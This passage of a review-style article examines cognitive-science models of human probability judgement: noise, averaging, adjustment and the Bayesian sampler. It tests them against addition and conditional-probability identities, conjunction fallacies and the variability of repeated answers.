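The average across all the pairs, weighted by the number of people, is about −3.5 points, which is about 2.8 standard errors from zero if the 498 scores are independent. Costello and Watts nevertheless report a Bayes factor of 19.85 in favour of equality between P(A) + P(B) and P(A and B) + P(A or B). With 498 scores and the usual settings, that is almost exactly the highest value the test can give, and it requires a mean difference of practically zero. A mean of −3.5 points would give a factor of about 0.4, so the data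 would be about twice as probable if the true mean was not zero. If scores from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the factor becomes about 2 in favour of zero. Both factors are weak evidence. Costello and Watts report the same 19.85 for an identity involving conditional probabilities, whose averages are not exactly zero either, so an error in both calculations seems likely.

Fisher and Wolfe (2014) tested the addition identity on descriptions of people's personalities in *A Further Examination of the Probability Theory + Variation Model* and concluded that judgements "adhered stochastically to the addition law". Costello and Watts give the average score from Fisher and Wolfe's 34 scenarios as −3 points, with a standard deviation of 20. They say the identity also holds for estimates of disease prevalence. The result therefore isn't limited to Irish weather, although a small negative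 average recurs.

People's judgements can be far from additive when the alternatives exclude each other. *Deep distortions in faces and places* (2025) compares how often participants accepted each of two identities for a famous face with how often they accepted "one or the other". The two separate rates added up to between 1.65 and 1.82 times the rate for "one or the other". Probability theory requires a ratio of 1, because each face belongs to only one person. The comparison includes no question about "both", so it gives no addition score.

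### One person's four numbers

In all of these experiments, individual sets of answers were much further from balance than the averages were. Scores in the first weather experiment were typically about 20 points from zero. If they followed a bell curve, only about one set in seven would be within 5 points of balance, and over a quarter would be more than 30 points away.

Costello and Watts nevertheless say that the identity "does hold in individual probability estimates". They base this on a plot of 498 pairs of sums, in which P(A) + P(B) and P(A and B) + P(A or B) have a correlation of 0.82 and the points lie evenly around the line where the two are equal. But the points would also lie evenly around that line if P(A) + P(B) were consistently 20 points too high for half the people and 20 points too low for the other half. The correlation doesn't measure whether the sums are equal either,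 since it would still be 0.82 if everyone's estimates for "A and B" and "A or B" were 10 points too high. Some of the correlation probably arises because certain people give high estimates for everything, which raises both sums. The Bayes factor tests whether the mean difference between the sums is zero, so it is about averages too.

*The Probabilities of Unique Events* tests whether each person's estimates are consistent with one another. In one experiment, 39 people estimated P(A), P(B) and P(A and B) for events that can happen only once. On 56% of trials, no probability measure could have produced the three estimates. Every participant gave at least one such set, and 27 did so on at least half of their trials. These errors were more common when people estimated "A and B" before its parts (62%) than after them (51%). Random error alone could produce many of these violations, but a model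 with the same noise for every question doesn't predict the effect of order.

The noise model does predict that individual scores will vary, but only about a third as much as people's did if they have 100 remembered cases and a noise rate of 0.25. Since the model's variance for the addition score is 4d(1 − d)/m, the observed spread and the estimate of d from the expansion identities together give the number of cases, m:

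| Events | Mean score | Standard deviation | Estimate of d | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, 83 people | 0.7 | 27.1 | 0.25 (assumed) | 10 |
| Weather, 66 people | −3.9 | 27.7 | 0.26 | 10 |
| Weather, 31 people | 0 | 31 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Weather, 29 people | −3 | 26 | 0.24 | 11 |
| Politics and economics, 33 people | −7 | 28 | 0.41 | 12 |
| Personality descriptions | −3 | 20 | 0.25 (assumed) | 19 |

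The figure of about 10 cases therefore holds across the weather experiments. If the judge draws a random sample from memory, the model needs slightly more, between 10 and 13 for the second weather experiment. Costello and Watts's main predictions don't depend on the number of cases, m, so a smaller memory doesn't contradict them. But it does mean the model can match the spread only by adjusting m afterwards or adding another source of error.

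The spread of the other sums is a better test because it doesn't require choosing m. If each answer in the second weather experiment has its own independent error, the addition score's standard deviation of 27.7 implies an error of about 13.9 points in each of the four answers it combines. A sum of three answers should then have a standard deviation of about 24, but the four such sums have standard deviations of about 29.

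The noise model can explain the difference if people have different noise rates. A person's noise rate, d, cancels out of the addition score but not out of the sums of three answers, so those sums vary more. To raise the standard deviation from 24 to 29 points, noise rates would need a standard deviation of about 17 points between people. With that figure, the model predicts standard deviations of about 43.5 and 51.6 points for the two sums that contain 2d. The observed values were 42.2 and 50.0.

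This is better evidence for the model than a mean near zero, because nothing was left to adjust in the calculation to fit the last two numbers. It also agrees with another of Costello and Watts's results. They estimated each person's d six times, once from each sum whose noise doesn't cancel, and the estimates had an average correlation of 0.79 across people. Some of that correlation arises because the sums share answers, but people do seem to differ consistently in how far their estimates are pulled towards one half.

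The noise rate d averages 25 points with a standard deviation of 17, so some people must have rates close to 50. Because their answers hardly depend on the events, their addition scores average zero whether or not they follow probability theory. Recalculating the mean score without these people would show how much they contribute to the near-zero averages.

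## Averaging rules that also satisfy the identity

Costello and Watts argued in *Surprisingly Rational* that there is no reason to expect rules of thumb to produce the matching biases needed for an average addition score of zero. They added that a rule that did produce them would be probability theory under another name.

In 2016 the psychologists Håkan Nilsson, Peter Juslin and Anders Winman published an objection, showing that a rule of thumb from their earlier work, in which people average their estimates for A and B, predicts the same results.

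### Why averages balance

Suppose a judge's estimates for two events are L and H, where L is the lower. To estimate "A and B", the judge takes a weighted average that leans towards L. To estimate "A or B", the judge takes one that leans equally far towards H. If w is the larger weight, between one half and 1, then

estimate for "A and B" = wL + (1 − w)H,

estimate for "A or B" = wH + (1 − w)L.

The two lines sum to L + H because the weights on each estimate add up to 1, so the addition score is zero for every pair of events and every w. With estimates of 0.3 and 0.8 and a w of 0.8, the judge gives 0.4 to "A and B" and 0.7 to "A or B". These are the balanced but incoherent numbers from the first section, which show both fallacies.

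If the weight on the higher estimate in "A or B" is v instead of w, the terms no longer cancel completely:

addition score = (w − v)(H − L).

For example, if w is 0.8 and v is 0.7, the estimate for "A or B" falls to 0.65 and the score is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A small difference in weights produces only a small imbalance, or none if the two events seem equally likely.

Equal weights might look like the sort of calibration that Costello and Watts thought implausible, but a judge can arrive at them without knowing the identity. "A or B" is false exactly when "not A" and "not B" are both true. A judge who applies the "and" rule to the two opposites, and subtracts the answer from 1, gets

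1 − [w(1 − H) + (1 − w)(1 − L)] = wH + (1 − w)L,

which is the "or" rule with the same weight.

Averaging also reproduces the sums that don't cancel. Assume that the judge's estimates for an event and its opposite add up to 1, as people's estimates do on average. The other balanced sum in Costello and Watts's second experiment is then zero as well. The expansion identity is off by

(1 − w) + (2w − 1)m,

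where m is the smallest of the estimates for A, B, "not A" and "not B". In the example, m is 0.2 and the excess is 0.32. The excess is always positive and is the same for A as for B, so averaging predicts the positive sums that the noise model attributes to misreading, including the two sums that are twice as large.

The simple noise model predicts the same excess for every pair of events, while averaging predicts that the excess will grow, up to 50 points, as both events approach 50%. The excess was about 25 points for the weather and about 40 for political and economic events. Averaging fits this difference if people were less sure about politics. The noise model can also fit it if people misread complicated events more often, as Costello and Watts expect.

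The 2014 argument against rules of thumb therefore fails. A judge who averages satisfies the identity every time, yet commits a conjunction fallacy whenever the estimates for the two events differ, which no judge who followed probability theory would do. Costello and Watts acknowledged in 2017 that averaging also predicts an addition score of zero.

### Why people might average

Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) give a reason to expect an averaging rule that doesn't depend on its fit to the data. Deliberate judgement takes in information one piece at a time and has limited capacity, which makes adding easier than multiplying. In three experiments, they recast probability problems in logarithms so that people could reach the right answer by adding, which reduced errors. People quickly learned to give correct answers in the additive format but had great difficulty with the multiplicative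 one. The experiments show that people find adding easier than multiplying, but they don't show that people average when they judge the weather.

When people know the probabilities of A and B only approximately, the weighted average of the two correlates better with the true probability of "A and B" than their product does, according to a 2009 finding cited in *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates*.

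Suppose two events, A and B, are independent, and a judge estimates their probabilities as 0.1 and 0.9. Extreme estimates are often extreme partly because of error, so the true probabilities may be closer to one half, say 0.18 and 0.82. The best estimate for "A and B" would then be about 0.15, while multiplying the judge's original estimates gives 0.09. A judge who allowed for error only on the "and" question would therefore answer 0.15 for "A and B" but 0.1 for A, which is a conjunction fallacy.

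### Whether departures from zero follow the gap or the sum

The accounts differ in which pairs of events they predict will score above or below zero. If a judge averages with unequal weights, scores should grow with the gap between the two estimates. If "and" and "or" questions add extra noise, scores should instead rise with P(A) + P(B).

Costello and Watts tested the second prediction in 2017 on their first weather experiment. They averaged the estimates for each of the 12 pairs, separately for people who estimated probabilities and people who estimated frequencies, which gave 24 average scores. The scores correlated at 0.58 with the sum of the estimates for A and B, and at 0.43 with the sum of the estimates for "A and B" and "A or B". In 19 of the 24 cases the score had the predicted sign, positive when P(A) + P(B) was more than 1 and negative when it was less.

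Costello and Watts concluded that these results favour extra noise, since averaging does not predict them. Unequal weights predict a correlation between the scores and the gap, which Costello and Watts didn't report. In their published averages it is about 0.18, too small to distinguish from zero with 24 values. The sum therefore predicts the scores better than the gap does.

The two published correlations are biased in opposite directions. The estimates for A and B are part of both the score and the first sum, so an error in either shifts both in the same direction and makes 0.58 too high. An error in a compound estimate shifts the second sum and the score in opposite directions, which makes 0.43 too low. The real correlation is probably between the two.

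On average, the score rises by about 1.1 points for every 10 points added to P(A) + P(B), and it is almost exactly zero when the two sum to 100 points. Both results fit the extra-noise formula, and the slope implies a Δd of about 0.05 or less. But errors at the ends of the scale would also raise "and" estimates for unlikely pairs and lower "or" estimates for likely ones. A judge who averaged and then moved each compound answer a tenth of the way to 50 would produce nearly the same slope. The correlations therefore support an extra pull towards 50 on the compound questions, but they do not show how people form the answers in the first place.

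They also leave much of the variation unexplained. In both groups, all three pairs that included "sunny" had negative scores and all three that included "windy" had positive ones. The averages were about −7 points for the "sunny" pairs and 6 for the "windy" pairs, and the slope accounts for only about 2 points of each.

*Surprisingly Rational* reports a mean score of 0.66 points for this experiment, but the 2017 paper reports −0.7 for both groups. The averages for the separate pairs imply that the minus sign is correct.

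### What the compound estimates look like

The averages contain stronger evidence than the addition scores do, because averaging restricts where each compound estimate can fall. It must lie between the estimates for A and B. The table compares four pairs from the frequency group with averages that use a w of 0.8:

| Pair | Estimates for the two events | "And" and "or" estimates | Averaging rule |
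|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, sleety | 77 and 20 | 33 and 66 | 31 and 66 |
| Cold, thundery | 76 and 13 | 22 and 67 | 26 and 63 |
| Cloudy, cold | 77 and 76 | 68 and 80 | 76 and 77 |
| Sunny, frosty | 39 and 31 | 25 and 55 | 33 and 37 |

Averaging fits the first two pairs well. The noise model fits them poorly, because extra noise can raise the average estimate for "A and B" above the average for A by at most Δd. For "cloudy and sleety" to be 13 points above "sleety", Δd would have to be at least 0.13, more than twice the value that the addition scores imply. The probability group also gave "A and B" higher estimates than the less likely event in both pairs, by 12 and 13 points.

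Averaging fails for the other two pairs. The estimates for "cloudy and cold" and "sunny and frosty" are lower than the estimates for either event alone, and the "or" estimates are higher than both. Counting predicts this, because some cloudy days are not cold and some cold days are not cloudy.

Fisk and Pidgeon's 1996 experiment, which Costello and Watts simulated, shows the same division. For all ten pairs of one likely and one unlikely event, the average estimate for "A and B" was higher than the average for the unlikely event. These ten pairs imply an average w of about 0.8. The noise simulation matched how often people committed the fallacy but put the average "and" estimates about 9 points too low. But for seven of the nine pairs of unlikely events, the average for "A and B" was below both the average for A and the average for B. Random error with a mean of zero can't bring an averaging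 judge's mean estimate below both.

People may therefore combine the two methods, for example by starting from a rough count and adjusting it towards the separate estimates. Any such blend of coherent counts and equally weighted averages would still satisfy the identity, because the two compound estimates add up to P(A) + P(B) under each method. The addition score can't measure how much each method contributes.

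### Whether noisier judges commit more fallacies

The accounts make opposite predictions about random error. Without it, a counting judge would never commit a fallacy, but an averaging judge would commit one whenever the two estimates differ. Random error therefore creates fallacies in the counting account, while in the averaging account it sometimes hides them by pushing the estimate for "A and B" below the lower of the two estimates. The averaging account predicts the 2009 finding that averaging a person's two answers produces more fallacies, although Costello and Watts could also reproduce it by simulating coarse answers.

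Costello and Watts point out that a noisy averaging judge should commit the conjunction fallacy at least half the time for every pair with unequal estimates, while the simple noise model predicts a rate of half or less. In Fisk and Pidgeon's data, the rates for individual pairs ranged from 7% to 84%, so both limits are wrong. Extra noise removes the noise model's upper limit. The averaging account would need a similar addition to explain the low rates.

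In their second weather experiment, Costello and Watts estimated each student's noise rate from the six sums in which noise does not cancel. Students with higher noise rates committed more fallacies, with a correlation of 0.57 for conjunction fallacies and 0.43 for disjunction fallacies. Costello and Watts concluded that this goes against the averaging account.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the six sums contain the same answers that determine the fallacies. If a student raised every estimate for "A and B" by 10 points, the estimated noise rate would rise by 5.8 points, and if the student lowered every estimate for "A or B" by 10 points, it would rise by 4.2 points. Both changes would also make fallacies more common, even if the student's answers were no more variable than before.

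Differences in w between averaging judges would have the same effect. With estimates of 0.3 and 0.8, a judge whose w is 0.9 gives 0.35 to "A and B" and misses the expansion identity by 0.26. A judge whose w is 0.7 gives 0.45 and misses it by 0.38. The second judge appears noisier and also commits a larger fallacy, which random error is less likely to hide. A fairer test would measure noise by asking the same people the same questions several times.

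Fisher and Wolfe's experiment with personality descriptions is a better test. The order of the questions sometimes made people's compound estimates noisier, and when it did, both fallacies became more common. Noisier judgements were also less likely to be consistent with how the events were related. Where the two models' predictions differed, Fisher and Wolfe found more support for noise than for averaging. They noted that the near-zero addition scores were consistent with both models.

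Fisher and Wolfe tested an earlier noise model, which Costello proposed in 2009. In that model, people use the formulas of probability theory to combine noisy estimates, for instance by multiplying P(A) by the probability of B given A, instead of counting cases of "A and B". It predicts more noise in "or" estimates than in "and" estimates, which Fisher and Wolfe didn't find. Their result counts against the use of formulas but not against the later model, in which both kinds of question have the same noise rate.

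In their second experiment, on conditional probabilities, the model fitted better when the events overlapped or one included the other than when they were identical, independent or mutually exclusive.

### Evidence for the added event

Crupi and Tentori's objection that fallacies depend on inductive confirmation applies to averaging models as well as noise models. In one of the comparisons behind it, described by Fisk and colleagues, people commit the conjunction fallacy more often for "bank teller and feminist" than for "bank teller and umbrella owner", although Linda is probably more likely to own an umbrella than to be a feminist. Her description suggests that she is a feminist but is irrelevant to whether she owns an umbrella.

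Under an averaging rule, the more probable addition should raise the estimate for "A and B" more, so the umbrella should produce more fallacies. The noise model is more flexible because its predictions depend on how often A and B occur together. With equal noise rates for both statements, it can explain the result only if people think a woman like Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller and an umbrella owner.

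A person who judged by confirmation, or how well the description supports each statement, would rate "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" and so commit the fallacy. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 women are bank tellers and 1 in 1,000 is a feminist bank teller, while among women who fit Linda's description the figures are 5 and 4. The description halves the probability of "bank teller" and quadruples the probability of "feminist bank teller". It therefore counts against the first statement and in favour of the second, even though "bank teller" is still more probable.

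Crupi and Tentori also questioned the phrase "surprisingly rational", because people's judgements would still be systematically wrong even if noise explained every conjunction fallacy. Costello and Watts accept this, but they apply "rational" to the process, not to its results. They call a process rational if its answers approach the correct ones as noise falls to zero. Averaging fails this test because removing the noise from an averaging judge makes the fallacies more regular.

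Costello and Watts replied to both comments in 2016. They later argued that researchers had proposed rules of thumb because they believed probability theory could not explain people's errors, so there is no longer a reason to propose such rules if noise explains those errors. This argument has some force against a rule invented to fit the fallacies, but less against averaging, because the experiments with logarithms give a separate reason to think that people combine quantities by adding.

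Objections like Crupi and Tentori's extend beyond the conjunction fallacy. Douven (2020), in *Can the Evidence for Explanatory Reasoning Be Explained Away?*, discusses an experiment in which people saw ten balls drawn from one of two urns. After each draw, they judged how well each urn explained the balls drawn so far and how probable it was that the balls came from the first urn. Their explanatory judgements helped predict their probability estimates even after the researchers accounted for the correct probabilities.

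Douven argues that memory errors are an unlikely cause, because a picture of the urns' contents stayed in view, and that random noise would not be expected to correlate with people's explanations. But the same misreading of the balls could have distorted a person's judgements of both explanation and probability, producing a correlation without explanation influencing probability. The experiment concerned how people revise their beliefs, so it does not test addition, but it illustrates the kind of pattern that independent errors on each question cannot produce.

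### Adjusting from a single estimate

Costello, Watts and Fisher later compared the noise model with a quantum model. In 2019, Fisk and colleagues proposed another alternative, in which most people estimate "A and B" by starting from the probability of the less likely event and moving up or down by a more or less random amount. They estimate "A or B" by starting from the more likely event. Neither estimate directly uses the probability of the other event.

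They suggest that people learn this from experience. In their example, a boy can play football after school only if two friends both come. One comes about 20% of the time and the other about 85%. He learns that his chances depend mostly on the first friend. This fits the probability limits, which put the chance that both come between 5% and 20%.

Adjustment can also satisfy the identity on average. If a judge gets the estimate for "A and B" by adding u to L and the estimate for "A or B" by adding v to H, the addition score is −(u + v). This score averages zero if the adjustments are equally likely to go up or down, or if people on average raise "and" estimates by as much as they lower "or" estimates. As with averaging, judges don't have to know the identity.

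Averaging and adjustment use the second event differently. If w is 0.8, averaging puts "A and B" above L by a fifth of the gap between the two estimates, and "A or B" below H by the same amount. Fisk and colleagues' account predicts that these two differences are unrelated, as they were in their data.

Much of the noise in individual answers has cancelled in Costello and Watts's weather averages. Across the 12 pairs in the two groups, the difference between the estimates for the less likely event and "A and B" correlates at about 0.7 with the difference between the estimates for "A or B" and the more likely event. Counting and equally weighted averaging both predict this correlation, but independent adjustments would not produce it.

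## Judgements from small mental samples

In the noise model, estimates move towards one half because people misread their memories. Zhu and colleagues argue that estimates should move the same way even without misreading, because this is a sensible correction for having only a few cases to go on. Their model, the Bayesian sampler, predicts the same average addition score as the noise model, but makes different predictions about conditional probabilities and about how much a person's answers vary when a question is repeated.

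### Correcting for a small sample

Suppose a judge wants to estimate how often it is cloudy, and only two days come to mind, both cloudy. The proportion in the sample is 100%, but two days are poor evidence that every day is cloudy. In the Bayesian sampler, the judge draws N cases from memory or imagination, adds β imaginary cases of "yes" and β of "no", and then works out the proportion. If S of the N cases are cloudy, the estimate is

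(S + β)/(N + 2β).

With a β of 1, two cloudy days out of two give 3/4.

β describes what the judge assumes about probabilities in general. A judge with a β of 1 assumes that every probability is equally common, while a judge with a β below 1 assumes that most events are either very likely or very unlikely. To find a realistic value, Zhu and colleagues combined the frequency of phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" in British texts with the numbers people attach to those phrases. The best fit was 0.27.

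On average S is N × P, so the average estimate is

[N/(N + 2β)]P + β/(N + 2β).

If d = β/(N + 2β), this becomes (1 − 2d)P + d, the noise model's formula. The addition score therefore averages zero and the expansion identity is off by d, as before. But d now measures the strength of the correction, which weakens as the sample grows, whereas in the noise model d stays the same however many cases are drawn. People who think longer about each question should therefore have smaller expansion errors if the sampling model is right, but not if the noise model is.

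In the weather experiments, d was about 0.25, which requires N to equal 2β. Zhu and colleagues limit β to at most 1 when they fit the model, so a judge with this d draws at most two cases. Drawing a single case gives a d of at most 1/3, which is too low for the political and economic questions, where the expansion identities were off by about 40 points. Those answers would need a β above 2, so the judge would have to expect most probabilities to be near 50%.

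Samples of two cases give about the right spread of scores. For events with probabilities of 0.3, 0.8, 0.25 ("both") and 0.85 ("at least one"), a judge with an N of 2 and a β of 1 has addition scores with a standard deviation of 29 points. The standard deviation in the first weather experiment was 27 points, which the noise model matched only with an assumed memory of about ten cases. However, this judge could answer only 25, 50 or 75. Zhu and colleagues suppose that people add further noise when they turn a sample into a number.

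An "and" or "or" question requires two checks on each case, so the judge may check fewer cases in the same time. This has the same effect on the averages as the extra noise Δd. With a β of 1, dropping from two cases to one raises d from 0.25 to 0.33, a Δd of 0.08. The Δd implied by the addition scores was 0.05 or less, so this explanation requires judges to drop a case on only some of the compound questions.

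### Accuracy in exchange for coherence

Simple proportions are reliably coherent only if the judge recalls the same cases for every question. Zhu and colleagues think such recall is unrealistic. Proportions from small samples are also inaccurate, since a sample of one case can give only 0% or 100%.

The correction makes estimates less extreme and usually closer to the truth. If all probabilities are equally common and the judge recalls two cases, the simple proportion has an average squared error of 0.083. Adding one imaginary case to each side halves it to 0.042. However, the corrected estimates violate the expansion identities even on average, whereas simple proportions satisfy them on average. Zhu and colleagues think the gain in accuracy justifies this for someone who could not have been coherent anyway.

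But the judge can gain accuracy and keep coherent averages by adding half an imaginary case to each of the four combinations of A and B. This adds 0.5 to the count for "A and B", 1 each to the counts for A and for B, and 1.5 to the count for "A or B". If the judge draws the same number of cases for every question, all the identities average zero. Zhu and colleagues describe this alternative and note that it is just as easy to calculate. People's expansion identities are far from zero, so people evidently don't use it.

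Zhu and colleagues suggest that people use the same correction for all events because it is often unclear whether an event is simple or compound. "Sleety", for example, could be one kind of weather or a mixture of rain and snow. But using one correction implies inconsistent assumptions. If "A and B" and "A and not B" each have an expected probability of one half before any cases come to mind, then A should be certain, yet the judge also expects one half for A. The incoherence therefore comes from using a simple, general rule, not from aiming for accuracy.

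### Conditional probabilities

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that A is true if B is, or P(A and B)/P(B). If 20 of 100 days were frosty, 10 were icy and 9 were both, the probability of frost given ice is 9/10 and the probability of ice given frost is 9/20. Multiplying each by the probability of its condition gives the same number, since 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.45 × 0.2 are both 0.09. The general rule is the Bayes-rule identity:

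P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A).

A judge in the noise model estimates the probability of frost given ice by picking out the remembered days that seem icy and reporting the fraction that also seem frosty. With a noise rate of 0.25, 30 of the 100 days seem icy on average, but only 7.5 of those were icy. The average estimate is therefore 0.41, although the true figure is 0.9.

Multiplying this estimate by the estimate for ice cancels the error. This estimate is the number of days that seem both icy and frosty divided by the number that seem icy, and the estimate for ice is the number that seem icy divided by the total number of days. Their product is the fraction of days that seem both icy and frosty. Starting from frost gives the same fraction, so the noise model predicts that the Bayes-rule identity will be zero on average, whatever the noise rate and however the events are related.

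The Bayesian sampler's judge thinks only of days that really were icy, counts the frosty ones and applies the usual correction. Nothing cancels, because the correction doesn't depend on how the events are related. With a d of 0.25, the two models give these averages:

| Estimate | True value | Noise model | Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosty | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Icy | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
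| Frosty given icy | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Icy given frosty | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Frosty given icy × icy | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Icy given frosty × frosty | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The sampler's two products match if A and B are independent or equally likely. Otherwise they differ, and the difference is largest for strongly related events.

In Costello and Watts's experiment with 60 students, the Bayes-rule identity was off by an average of −1 point in one block and 0 in the other. The estimate for "A and B" exceeded P(A given B) × P(B) by about 12 points, half the error in the expansion identities, as they had predicted. These results don't favour the noise model over the sampler, because the sampler's predictions are nearly the same when events are only weakly related.

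### Two experiments on related weather

For a sharper test, Zhu and colleagues used an identity that splits A according to whether B is true:

P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) = P(A).

The noise model predicts that estimates will satisfy this identity on average. The sampler predicts that the left side will be too high when both events are unlikely and usually occur together. In the frost example, the left side is 0.43 and the right side is 0.35. When both events are likely and usually occur together, the left side should be too low.

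Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about icy and frosty weather, both uncommon in England, and about normal and typical weather, both common. They tested four versions of the identity for each pair. For icy and frosty, all four gave values above zero, with Bayes factors from 5.5 to over 17,000 in favour of a difference. For normal and typical, three were below zero and the other was close to zero. The sampler predicts these directions, whereas the noise model predicts zero in all eight cases.

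These pairs are nearly synonyms, so someone might reason that icy weather must be frosty and answer 100 without sampling anything. Zhu and colleagues found similar results when they excluded everyone who gave any extreme answers. The sampler also fitted poorly on "or" questions with one negated event, such as "icy or not frosty", but leaving out all the "or" questions reduced its lead only slightly.

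In their other experiment, 84 people judged two pairs of weather events, cold and rainy, and windy and cloudy. The sampler predicts only tiny departures from zero for such weakly related pairs, so the near-zero results fit both models. Zhu and colleagues also asked about warm and snowy weather but left it out of the analysis in case people treated the combination as impossible. That pair is strongly related, so it could have served as another test.

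The sampler fitted average answers better for 40 of the 59 people in the first experiment and 52 of the 84 in the second, while the noise model fitted better for 18 and 32. The sampler also fitted the individual answers better if judges could draw at most 17 cases. If they could draw more, the models tied in the first experiment and the noise model fitted better in the second.

The noise model failed the icy and frosty test because of its account of conditional questions, not because it assumes misreading. Suppose the judge thinks only of days that really were icy, as in the sampler, but sometimes misreads whether they were frosty. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this version of the noise model has the same averages as the sampler for every question. They add that if this version is correct, misreading may be useful, because it improves estimates from small samples just as the imaginary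 cases do.

### How much repeated answers vary

Since averages can't separate misreading from correction, researchers have turned to the variation between one person's answers to the same question. The sources of variation in each model lead to different patterns. The table gives the standard deviation of a single estimate, in points, when d is 0.25:

| Underlying probability | Misreading a fixed memory of 10 cases | Misreading a fresh sample of 10 cases | Bayesian sampler, 2 cases |
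|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 13.7 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| 0.5 | 13.7 | 15.8 | 17.7 |

With a fixed memory, estimates vary by the same amount for all events. Drawing fresh samples adds random variation, which is largest for events that happen half the time. In the Bayesian sampler, sampling is the only source of variation, so estimates for an impossible event don't vary. No sampled case is ever a "yes", so the judge always reports d.

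In 2023, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, turned this into a test that doesn't require knowing anyone's underlying probabilities. If M is a person's average answer to a question, the variance of the answers is

M(1 − M)/N

for a judge who misreads fresh samples, and

M(1 − M)/N − d(1 − d)/N

for the Bayesian sampler. A graph of variance against M(1 − M) should therefore be a straight line with a slope of 1/N. It passes through zero in the first case and starts below zero in the second. A fixed memory gives a flat line above zero.

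Sundh and colleagues applied the test to Zhu and colleagues' two experiments, including the warm and snowy pair, and to two new ones. In one of the new experiments, people judged the probability of more weather events. In the other, they judged one-off events, such as Joe Biden winning a second term as US president. In total, 323 people answered each question three times.

| Experiment | People | Slope | Starting point | Cases sampled (N) | β | d |
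|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy and frosty, normal and typical | 59 | 0.372 | −0.026 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Cold and rainy, windy and cloudy, warm and snowy | 84 | 0.150 | −0.007 | 6.7 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Snowy and stormy, thundery and humid, mild and foggy | 69 | 0.324 | −0.024 | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Future events | 111 | 0.156 | −0.006 | 6.4 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

All four lines slope upwards and start below zero, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. The upward slope means the variation can't come mainly from misreading a fixed memory. The variation is large. On the first line, a person whose average answer is 50% would give answers with a standard deviation of 26 points, compared with 9 points for an average of 10%. The values of β are also close to the 0.27 from language, even though the language data played no part in the calculation.

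Other studies also found the upward slope. *Variance and accuracy in probability estimation from samples*, a 2020 doctoral thesis from University College Dublin, reports four experiments in which the variance of estimates followed the formula for a sampled proportion and was large enough to explain the conjunction and disjunction fallacies. In *Noise in Cognition*, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the same peak in variance near one half when people repeatedly estimate the share of shapes on a screen. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) reports it for language models.

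The evidence for the correction is that the line starts below zero, and this evidence is less secure. In simulations by Sundh and colleagues, the method detected the correction in all 100 experiments that included it and in none of the 100 that didn't. Most other errors, such as typing mistakes, would raise the line. However, only 76 of the 323 people had lines that individually started significantly below zero, although three answers per question are too few to detect most small corrections.

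Other processes could lower the line too. Sundh and colleagues name one in which people represent a probability by the logarithm of its odds, and noise in that quantity produces the same pattern if it is large enough. People may also repeat their answers more when an event is rare. Someone who answers 5 every time for "thundery" has an average above zero and no variance, like the sampler's judge. The simulated judges didn't round or remember their answers, so the simulations don't test this possibility.

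The values of d are also much too small to explain the averages. In the Irish weather experiments, the expansion identities were off by about 25 points, and a d of 0.04 to 0.08 accounts for only 4 to 8 of those points, or slightly more if judges draw fewer cases for compound questions. Sundh and colleagues accept that people may misread cases as well as correct for small samples, because their test can't detect misreading. They suspect misreading plays only a small part, since earlier work on the noise model often assumed a d of about 0.1. But if the total pull is 0.25, people would have to misread 20% to 23% of cases as well as making the correction. On these figures, misreading, the noise model's explanation, accounts for most of the pull towards one half, and the sampler's correction accounts for a minor part.

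Repeated answers also help to explain why individual sets of estimates are so unbalanced. With an N of 6.7 and a d of 0.05, the values from the experiment with the most ordinary weather pairs, the addition score for the earlier example has a standard deviation of 29 points. With the values from the other two weather experiments, it is about 40. The standard deviation in the Irish experiments was about 27. Those experiments involved different people and events, but the comparison suggests that random variation in a person's own answers is large enough to account for the imbalance.

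The results are a problem for the usual averaging rule, in which people combine two numbers and make a random error of constant size. When Sundh and colleagues simulated this rule, they got nearly flat lines that started above zero. If people instead averaged two estimates that each came from a sample, the peak near one half would remain, but averaging would remove some of the error. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and two equally variable estimates, the variance of the average is about a third lower than that of either estimate, whereas people's "and" and "or" estimates tend to vary more than their simple ones.

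Sundh and colleagues also found that Zhu and colleagues' method for fitting individual answers overestimates the number of cases a judge draws, by about 20 on average in simulations. This weakens the one result in those experiments that favoured the noise model, because that result depended on judges drawing 24 cases or more.

### Linked samples and lopsided corrections

So far the judge has drawn each case independently, but successive thoughts tend to be related. People listing animals, for example, name similar ones in a row. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, let each case depend on the one before. Their model keeps the correction, so it makes approximately the same predictions for the average identities and for the variance of repeated answers. It also covers choices, confidence and response times.

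Links between questions would matter more for the addition score. A judge who always used the same sample for all four questions would score exactly zero every time but would never change an answer. People's answers do change, so they must draw at least some new cases each time. Reusing some old cases would bring individual scores closer to zero without affecting the average.

The 2023 model also allows the correction to be lopsided. After a trial in which one option was right, the judge begins the next with an extra imaginary case in that option's favour. In *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements*, Tee, Sundh and colleagues found evidence of a lopsided correction in five experiments on dice rolls. People's estimates leaned towards low numbers instead of towards 50%, and they varied most at a point below 50%.

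Suppose a judge draws two cases and adds half a case to "yes" and one and a half to "no". The judge's answers vary most when an event has a probability of 0.5, and their average is then (1 + 0.5)/4, or 0.375. The addition score still averages zero, because the judge adds the same amounts for all four questions.

Misreading can be lopsided too, but when a judge misreads fresh samples, the variance is always M(1 − M)/N, which peaks at an average answer of 50% whatever the error rates. Tee and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian sampler can explain the lower peak but the noise model's pull towards one half cannot.

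## Quantum models and the order of questions

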